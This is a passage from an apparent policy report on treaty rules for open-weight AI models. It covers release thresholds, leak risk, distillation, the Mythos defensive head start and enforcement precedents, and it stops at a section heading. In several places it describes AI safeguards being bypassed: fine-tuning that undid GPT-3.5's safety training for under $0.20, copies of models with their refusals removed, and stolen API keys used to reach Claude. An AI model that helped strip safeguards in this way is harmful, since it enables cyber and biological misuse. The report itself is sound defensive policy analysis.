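The last case is a model published in a state outside the treaty. Member states could ban their own hosting sites and cloud companies from offering it, but people could still download it elsewhere. If the model matched the best closed ones, the members' restrictions on the same abilities would protect almost nobody. Any treaty without China would have this problem from the first day. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and cites a British estimate that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability.

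### The case for openness

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models may displace the danger instead of reducing it. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions offering the chips that AI models need. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters, and China about 15%. People elsewhere can either rent a foreign model or download one. If they can no longer download one, Gomes expects them to use unofficial channels, depend more on foreign clouds or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation, leaving the authorities less able to see what is happening. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted NVIDIA chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

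This evidence applies more to companies and office workers than to terrorists. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot would probably be happy with an approved one. A terrorist would avoid a monitored service anyway, so the risk depends on whether an equally capable unmonitored model exists. Gomes is right, however, that a restriction needs a supervised alternative, because otherwise honest users have a reason to help evade it.

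Gomes also points out that closed models are vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples that customers submit and cut off those who abuse the service. Gomes would prefer to leave weights open and build safeguards into chips, which could record or limit what people run on them. That might one day work for the largest models, but it would not affect chips already in use, and many smaller models run on ordinary computers.

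The argument about independence is stronger. When Anthropic disabled its models in June 2026, customers abroad lost access because of an American government decision. A downloaded model would have kept working. *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (闫, 2026) describes SEA-LION, a family of models that AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION's flagship is based on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An article in Just Security argues that most governments and universities will never be able to build a frontier model from scratch, and that an American retreat from open models would steer them towards Chinese ones.

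A country can have this independence without owning a model that helps people make biological weapons. Translation, teaching and most office work could still run on open models if a treaty restricted only a few dangerous abilities. Cyber abilities are harder to separate, because a model that programs well is usually also good at finding security flaws. A treaty would therefore need to offer poorer countries something in return, such as a promise not to cut off vetted foreign customers without notice.

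Open weights also help research. Some studies of how models work internally require the weights, and scientists outside the big companies have used DeepSeek's R1 for safety research. Supervised access to closed models could be enough for some of this work, but a company might turn away its critics, so an independent body would have to choose which researchers get access.

Businesses mainly stress cost and competition. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open models and argued that lower AI costs benefit every industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This is a good argument against a general ban, but a much weaker one against a rule for the most dangerous models, since most businesses have no use for the restricted abilities.

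Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 after its July break-in supports this, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3 too. But restricted access can also favour defenders. The members of Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. That head start most helped the organisations on Anthropic's list and users of the software they repaired. A small company without such access may still depend on an open model.

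Özcan and colleagues take an intermediate position in *Beyond the Binary*. They would make openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Independent evaluators would help set the thresholds, governments would enforce them, and both would prepare society for the models that were released. They object that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In a later article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel again argue that better safeguards and standards could make open releases safer.

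This position requires evidence that developers can't yet produce for a highly dangerous model. If safeguards fail after a few hundred training steps, no honest assessment can rely on them. In practice, the top tier would therefore stay closed until the science improved. That still seems better than either extreme, because developers of less dangerous models could publish freely and developers of highly dangerous ones would have a reason to invest in data filtering.

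### What a treaty could require

The main options differ in how much they would interfere with publication.

| Rule | What it would stop | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing, apart from what developers choose to hold back | Nothing for open research, but the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone |
| Testing before release | Publication by developers who haven't checked what an altered copy could do | Time, computing and scarce experts |
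| Weights stay closed above a capability threshold | Lawful downloads of the most dangerous models | Less outside research and more dependence on a few suppliers |
| Delayed release | Misuse of the downloaded model during the delay | A wait for honest users, and no protection afterwards |
| Duties on hosting sites | Easy downloads of models known to be dangerous | Screening of huge numbers of files, with some wrongful removals |

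Having no rule is defensible while open models are well behind closed ones, or while they add little to what a criminal could already do. Specialists call this addition "marginal risk". But a rule based only on marginal risk can let the total risk keep growing. Suppose each new model may be 5% more dangerous than the best one already public. After ten releases, the limit would have risen by 63%. Tse and colleagues also warn that successive risks add up, and recommend periodic reviews of the total.

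Testing is the least controversial duty. Tests should follow the gpt-oss example and measure what a skilled attacker could get out of the model after altering it. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive tests and outside audits only for open models more capable than the best closed models, with light checks for those far behind. But if the duty sets no threshold for release, a developer could find that its model is dangerous and publish it anyway.

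A threshold would close that gap. Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a company can compensate for a closed model's dangerous ability by monitoring users. Under their three-zone system, developers may publish green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. The threshold also depends on how well a society can defend itself, so a model too dangerous to publish in 2026 might be acceptable after DNA screening improves or software repairs become widespread. Governments would have to agree on tests and trust each other's results, so this option is the hardest to negotiate.

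A delay helps only if defenders can use the time. It is therefore useful against cyberattacks, because companies can fix software flaws once someone finds them. It helps much less against biological weapons, because a few months are rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

The release of GLM-5.3 also suggests that delays need a minimum length. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, gave vetted security partners access before wider users, and published the weights on 28 August. A Concordia AI researcher believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds. Tse and colleagues present it as an example of good practice, although Z.ai co-wrote their framework. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the company used the extra two weeks for a full safety evaluation. Two weeks may be enough to test a model,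 but many organisations take longer to install software patches. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that offer the model to others as a service, so the requirement is unlikely to apply to any criminal gang.

Hosting sites are the last convenient point of control after publication. They could check who downloads the riskier models and remove copies with their safeguards stripped out. Hugging Face alone had more than two million public models by 2025, and Casper and colleagues report that such sites struggle to find the ones that break their rules. Software could help by comparing weights to establish which model another came from. But a determined person would use a different site or get the file from a friend, so this duty would mainly stop casual misuse.

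The best combination is probably compulsory testing for leading models, a minimum delay for those with strong cyber abilities, and closed weights for any model that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Hosting sites would support all three rules. Most open models would need only simple documentation.

### Published material and free speech

Export law was not designed to stop publication. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. American export regulations generally exempt information that is already public, since requiring a licence to sell it to one foreign buyer makes little sense if anyone can read it in a library.

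A January 2025 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this exemption to AI. The rule introduced a licence requirement for the weights of certain advanced closed models. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that it covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations but excluded weights that counted as "published", which could depend on the model's licence terms. A company would have needed permission to send a closed model to one customer in a controlled country, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

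Removing the exemption would create other problems. According to an article in Just Security, export licences would force developers of open models to check every user, which would end open access, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The second problem is serious for a treaty against terrorists and criminals, because an export rule covers only foreign recipients and would not stop an American terrorist from obtaining a model within the country.

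A direct ban on publication would avoid this problem but might violate the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel rejected a licensing system for publishing encryption software. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

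People publish model weights mainly so that others can run the model, not so that others can read them for ideas, as programmers do with source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. A government could defend a ban on dangerous weights in the same way, but no one can be sure it would win. Signing a treaty wouldn't settle the matter, because the US Constitution takes precedence over treaties. A narrow rule with a clear technical threshold, a quick decision and a right of appeal would have a much better chance than a general ban.

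### US, Chinese and APEC policy in 2026

The US government was treating domestic open models more leniently than closed ones. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine certain AI models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed companies how the tests would work. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that the tests covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models were exempt. The government might still review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply.

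This is a strange order of priorities, because developers can correct or withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one. The exemption does little harm while American open models are well behind the frontier, but it would be hard to justify for an open model that caught up. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else.

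Chinese open models were causing a separate argument in Washington, partly about competition. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned the government against broad restrictions. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a White House list of 15 critical technologies also left out open-weight AI. The Business Software Alliance was still lobbying Congress in December.

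China supports open models and relies mostly on guidance to manage their risks. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, specify forbidden uses, and tell users about the risks and their responsibilities. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that China's binding rules on generative AI services applied to both open and closed models, but mainly covered matters such as content control and users' rights. Z.ai itself chose to delay its release.

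The two governments have agreed on one sentence about open models. It appears in a statement from an AI forum that China hosted for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) members in Chengdu on 24 July 2026. APEC (2026) encourages members to support open-source models and projects that use "strong security assurance through development and deployment", while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that all 21 economies backed the text.

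The sentence is useful to treaty negotiators because it supports both openness and security. But it only encourages them, and it doesn't define "strong security assurance" or specify when a developer should keep a model closed. A Chinese official could say that Z.ai's two-week evaluation was enough, and an American official could cite Anthropic's tests to argue that it wasn't. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that on 17 November Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials' meeting, said members had reached an important consensus on AI and were focusing on its safe deployment and responsible use.

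## Leaks, copying and how long restricted access lasts

A rule that keeps a dangerous model closed works only until criminals can get the same ability another way. Someone may leak or steal the weights. Another developer may publish an equally capable open model. A competitor may copy the ability by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Or training may become so cheap that a small group can build its own model. The restriction stops working when the first of these happens, so extra protection against leaks helps little if an equally capable open model is due next month.

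### Weight leaks so far

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A user of the web forum 4chan then posted a public download link, and within days people were running the model on laptops. Meta had checked who received the weights but could not control where they went next. The French developer Mistral also had a leak in January 2024, when a compressed copy of one of its older models appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

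The best-known incidents of 2026 did not expose model weights. Anthropic leaked source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, but not the weights of the model behind it. The group that gained access to Mythos Preview in April did not copy its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group found the model using information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

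These cases are too few to show how often weights leak. They are also a biased sample, because the LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known only when someone posted the files publicly, and a thief who wants to use or sell a model has good reason to keep the theft secret.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Even a small risk at each company adds up when several companies hold the same dangerous ability. Suppose that eight organisations hold such weights and that each has a 5% chance of a leak in any year. (All the figures here are illustrative.) If the risks are independent, the chance that all eight get through a year without a leak is 0.95^8, or 66%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 34% in one year and 71% in three. For *n* holders, a yearly risk *p* and *t* years, it is

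1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

| Holders and yearly risk | At least one leak in 1 year | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at 5%, independent | 34% | 71% |
| Three at 5%, independent | 14% | 37% |
| Eight at 1%, independent | 8% | 21% |
| Seven at 1% and one at 20%, independent | 25% | 59% |
| Eight at 5%, of which 3 points come from a shared weakness | 18% | 45% |

Reducing the number of holders helps a great deal, and so does improving security at the weakest one. In the fourth row, bringing the careless company up to the others' standard would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 25% to 8%, while making the other seven perfectly secure would cut it only to 20%. A treaty body with few inspectors should therefore send them to the weakest holder first.

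In the last row, all eight companies use the same flawed software, so their leaks tend to happen in the same year and the chance of a year with no leak goes up. But this assumes that the shared weakness replaces part of each company's own risk. If the 3% came on top of the original 5%, the yearly chance of a leak would rise to 36%. A shared failure could also release several different models at once, which defenders would have to deal with together. Better AI hacking tools could raise every holder's risk at the same time. If each holder's yearly risk were 10%, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 57%.

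If eight holders each have a 5% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak within six months is about 19%. If a comparable open model takes six months to appear, it will usually end the restriction before a leak does. Leaks matter more when a treaty holds back open releases, because the weights then have to stay secret for years.

### How far open models lag behind

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did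 about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Other measurements of the lag differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the next version, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities in October. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on a general index of capability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a longer lag on those with private questions.

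| What the test measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General capability, first months of 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack, July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Combined cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Various abilities, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, private tests | 8–10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. But a criminal doesn't need a model that matches the best one at everything. Price also matters, and AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Claude models.

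The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. In September 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and faster version of its model. The software blogger jyn estimates that a computer able to run it costs between $5,000 and $15,000, and reports that another group soon published a copy with the refusals removed. When jyn wrote, nobody had directly tested the small version's hacking skills, so how closely they matched the full model's was a guess.

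All these figures come from a period when a few companies, nearly all of them Chinese, chose to publish their best models. If Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing, the lag could lengthen suddenly. No improvement in American data centres would have the same effect.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model into a weaker one, a developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the weaker one to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights or training methods. In an early example from 2023, Stanford University researchers spent less than $600 to create Alpaca by training a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model.

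In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

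It is unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. An unnamed US official in the Reuters report called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks, suggested the model might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about eight weeks before GLM-5.2 came out, so if the accusation is true, distillation can be very fast.

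Weight security does nothing to prevent distillation, which trains a copy on a model's answers and doesn't require access to its weights. Customer checks and limits on bulk use can slow distillation. Restricting a model to vetted organisations also leaves distillers far fewer answers to collect. A filter that blocks questions about making pathogens denies those answers to distillers as well as to terrorists. Distillation is probably a bigger threat to restrictions on cyber abilities than to restrictions on biological ones, because hacking skill overlaps with ordinary programming, which any public account can elicit.

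### Falling training costs

Up to 2023, algorithmic progress halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a fall of roughly 65% a year. At that pace, the cost of a training run like Grok 4's would drop from $490 million to about $60 million after two years and less than $3 million after five. Cheaper chips would lower it further.

Some developers have beaten this trend. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the general index, compared with 147 for Grok 4, released half a year earlier, but used an estimated 86 times less computing in training. This comparison is extreme because Grok 4's training run was unusually large, and the figure for its computing is a rough estimate. GPT-5 scored 150 with about 11 times as much computing as K2.5.

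At Grok 4's price for computing, K2.5's training run would have cost just under $6 million, which a large ransomware gang could afford. But by the time such a gang could train a given model, someone else would almost certainly have published one as good. Falling costs matter more because they let more legitimate companies build a dangerous model. Each new company increases *n* in the formula for leaks and is another possible source of a leak or an open release.

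### What to do after a leak

A treaty can't prevent every leak, so it should set out what happens in the days after one. The company would first have to tell its government, perhaps within 24 hours, and the government would then tell the other parties in confidence. The notice should state which model has leaked, whether the thief has all of the weights, and how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, which the company should already have tested. An immediate public announcement would be unwise because it would alert criminals that the file was worth looking for.

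Defenders most need to be warned of a leak, but a warning helps only if they act on it. After the US National Security Agency lost control of a tool for breaking into Windows computers, Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, about a month before hackers published the tool. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch by May and June, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used the tool to spread around the world. NotPetya alone caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

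After a leak, developers should also give more defenders, such as hospital security staff, access to the best closed models, because there is less reason to restrict access once criminals have the leaked model's abilities.

Removing a stolen model from hosting sites is worthwhile but has only a modest effect. jyn argues that banning the hosting of GLM-5.3-flash in America and Europe would be almost useless, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites and another laboratory would eventually release something as good. The LLaMA weights spread by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers, so there was no central site to shut down. A removal order would at least stop respectable companies from selling a stolen model as a service. Cloud companies could also search for the digital fingerprints of known stolen files, though a thief can change a file's fingerprint by fine-tuning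 or compressing the model.

Governments would want to trace the leak to its source. A forensic watermark could show which site lost the file, and access logs might show who copied it. This helps inspectors repair the weak point and prosecutors find an insider. But tracing the leak doesn't reveal everyone who now has a copy, and if the police seize one, they can't prove that it was the last.

A leaked model can become more dangerous over time, because others may discover better ways to fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. But a hacking model also loses some of its value as people fix the flaws it can find, while a model that explains how to make a pathogen stays useful for much longer.

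### The dispute over what the time is worth

If every restriction ends eventually, a treaty needs some plan for using the time the restrictions provide. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present their controls on chips, weights and AI services as a form of nonproliferation, like the controls on nuclear weapons. They are concerned with attacks so destructive that even one success would be unacceptable.

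In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that terrorists will try to use AI, that society is badly prepared, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she objects to trying to keep dangerous models out of reach indefinitely. She argues that a policy aimed at the frontier covers whichever models are currently the most advanced, which remain expensive, while a policy against terrorism has to restrict a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, which keeps getting cheaper to achieve.

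Toner thinks AI behaves as uranium would if the amount needed for a bomb shrank every year. Governments could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would end up investigating anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

Toner proposes treating the gap between the frontier and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Power companies could rework their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, monitor disease and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. The buffer can start before a dangerous model exists if tests and forecasts give enough warning. Toner believes it has already started for models that help novices make known pathogens.

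Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are more sceptical of restrictions. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and that it can gain a few months at most. To gain more time, they argue, governments would have to license models and restrict open weights, and would need new powers with every new technology. They prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that finds software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders had fuller access to their own systems.

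Both essays face good objections. A fuzzer finds possible flaws, but the best AI models can also turn a flaw into a working attack. Resilience depends on thousands of hospitals, schools and local councils, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves doubt that the US government is competent enough to organise it. If these organisations don't repair their systems, keeping the tool from criminals for an extra six months is worth more. Toner concedes that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive together.

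Supporters of nonproliferation can also answer that the best models could always protect people against weaker ones. Toner replies that this may work in some cases, but someone still has to build and install those defences, which is itself a form of adaptation. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against relying on restriction alone, because a society that had not invested in resilience would have no other protection if one technical advance made dangerous models cheap to train.

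In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker still needs. But a better model may supply some of that skill, and vaccines take years. The case for withholding an ability as long as possible is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

The two camps differ less on treaty design than their slogans suggest. Toner supports the existing delay between closed and open models, and sees little to object to in proposals to hold back open releases of new capabilities by a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access "might be helpful in the short run". Hendrycks and colleagues would use the same tools, securing weights and requiring safeguards. The camps disagree mainly about how long to keep using these tools and how intrusive they may become. A treaty could settle part of this disagreement by attaching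 a defence plan and a review date to every restriction. Governments that wanted to extend a restriction would have to show how they had used the time so far.

Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about executives bypassing ordinary lawmaking applies less to a treaty that a legislature has debated and approved than to the emergency orders they mainly have in mind.

### How long the Mythos buffer lasted

The head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a test of the idea. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found a major advance in building exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Soon afterwards, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones.

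| Date in 2026 | What became available | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, to selected organisations | None |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI | 16 days |
| June | Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards | 2 months |
| 28 August | The weights of GLM-5.3 | Just under 5 months |
| November | The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months |

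Among closed models, Anthropic's lead was very short. AISI says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. But OpenAI could still monitor its users and close their accounts, so the time before criminals could get similar ability depended mainly on how soon open models caught up.

The open models of early summer did not end the lead held by closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American test in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2%.

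Whether GLM-5.3 ended the buffer in August is debatable. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, thought that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag, counted back from the release of the weights, would make GLM-5.3 slightly weaker, putting it at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

Clearer evidence came in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's was the first open model to match Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model got through the hardest network. The buffer therefore lasted between just under five and about seven months, close to the estimate that IAPS had cited.

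Some defenders used Mythos Preview well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting access to the model, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how the company later brought Mythos 5 to more defenders and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security.

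Finding flaws was easier than getting the fixes to users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update, and an attack needed only one click from the victim. So even a company that had used the buffer very well was exposed until it delivered its fixes. Other organisations take far longer, and as jyn remarks, a patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012.

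The end of the buffer did not bring immediate disaster. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In a second article, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view but admitted being nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how companies handle software.

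This history fits two explanations. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, since a criminal with an exploit still has to get it onto a victim's computer and make money from it. Or the danger may have been real, but five months of repairs removed many of the easiest targets before criminals had the tools. The October disclosures don't show which is right, because a disclosure usually means only that somebody found and reported a flaw. Records of actual break-ins would be better evidence, especially if they showed whether attackers used an open model and whether a patch was already available. A treaty could require governments to collect and share these records, so that the parties would know more about the value of a delay when they negotiated the next one.

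## Treaty forms that make states police private actors

Companies would have to secure model weights, check customers and report leaks, but a treaty binds only governments. Each of its duties must therefore become national law before it applies to a developer or reseller. The Chemical Weapons Convention came to apply to American firms in this way. The United States passed an implementation act in 1998, backed by Department of Commerce regulations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

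A treaty that makes states police private actors can fail if a government does not pass or enforce the necessary law, or if a company breaks it. Several existing instruments deal with the same problem for weapons, nuclear material, money and hacking tools.

### Duties to legislate and to guard

Resolution 1540 is the most direct attempt to dictate national law. The Security Council adopted it in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every UN member, including states that would never have signed a treaty on the subject. It requires governments to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing.

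The check on compliance is weak. Governments report on their laws to a committee of the Council's members. The committee has a small group of experts but no inspectors, and it cannot impose sanctions. Nearly every government has sent at least one report, though some took more than a decade. The reports show which laws exist but give much less information about whether anyone enforces them. The resolution also depends on governments controlling their territory. UN investigators concluded that ISIS used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015, in an area where the Syrian government could not have enforced any law.

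A Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540 of 2004, would avoid years of ratification, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. In 2004 several governments were already uneasy about fifteen states legislating for all the others. A law can forbid all private possession of nerve gas, because no private person needs a chemical weapon. A similar ban wouldn't suit AI models, because private companies build them and most of their users are harmless. An AI law would have to distinguish authorised holders from unauthorised ones. Border controls would contribute little, since customs officers can't see a model file crossing the border in encrypted traffic.

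The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the closest existing model for a weight security duty. The original convention of 1980 mainly protected material in international transport. An amendment agreed in 2005 requires each party to protect nuclear material and facilities on its own territory against theft and sabotage, to name a responsible authority, and to find and recover stolen material. Among other things, its twelve principles put the main responsibility on licence holders and tie the level of protection to a current threat assessment. They also require stricter protection for more dangerous material, and two kilograms of fresh plutonium are enough for the highest category.

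A treaty on model weights could copy much of this structure. It could use RAND's classes of attacker as the threat assessment, and tests of dangerous abilities instead of amounts in kilograms.

Parties to the convention report their laws to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and meet to review how the convention is working, but it gives inspectors no right of entry. At a government's invitation, the agency can send foreign specialists to assess the country's protection. Many governments have invited them, and each host decides how much of the result to publish. Ratification was the slowest part. The amendment came into force only in 2016, eleven years after governments agreed on it. That delay is longer than the time between the invention of the transformer and the end of 2026.

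The duty to recover stolen material has no real equivalent for software, because a thief may still have other copies after one is recovered. For model weights, the useful part of this duty would be warning other governments.

### Peer review and criminal law

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 without a treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, including customer checks by banks. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these standards, as members or through regional bodies.

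Specialists from other governments review each country, partly through a visit. They grade its laws against the 40 recommendations and, separately, how well the system works in practice. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" and has to follow an action plan. The worst cases go on a "black list", where North Korea and Iran have been for years. Other governments tell their banks to take special precautions when dealing with countries on the black list.

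The lists have force because banks and investors react to them. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Governments therefore change their laws, but peer review has evidently been less effective at getting criminals caught. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but it graded their results much lower. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of criminal money.

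An AI body could copy both the separate grades and the lists. Companies in member states would apply stricter checks to customers and resellers in a listed country, or refuse them vetted access. This would work for access but not for weights. Criminals usually want their money back in the banking system, where a bank can question it, but someone who has downloaded a model never needs to deal with a law-abiding company again. The listed countries would also mainly be ones with weak administrations, many of them poor, so listing a country before offering it help would be unfair.

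The UN Convention against Cybercrime targets the offenders themselves. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to come into force. Article 11 requires parties to criminalise making, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data or damaging data and systems, if the person intends someone to use it for such an offence. It also covers passwords and other access credentials, which would include the stolen API keys that attackers used to reach Claude. The article exempts authorised security testing.

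Parties will meet regularly to discuss how the convention is working, but no one will inspect them. The convention has no record yet. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention contains a very similar offence, but criminals still sell malware and passwords, often from countries that won't extradite them.

Article 11 would probably cover a chatbot built for criminals, such as WormGPT. It would not cover a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody designed it primarily for crime. A copy with its refusals removed is a harder case. Some people make such copies for research or because the refusals annoy them, so a prosecutor would have to prove intent. The article applies only to computer offences, so it would not cover a model adapted to help with biological weapons.

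### What the published AI drafts cover

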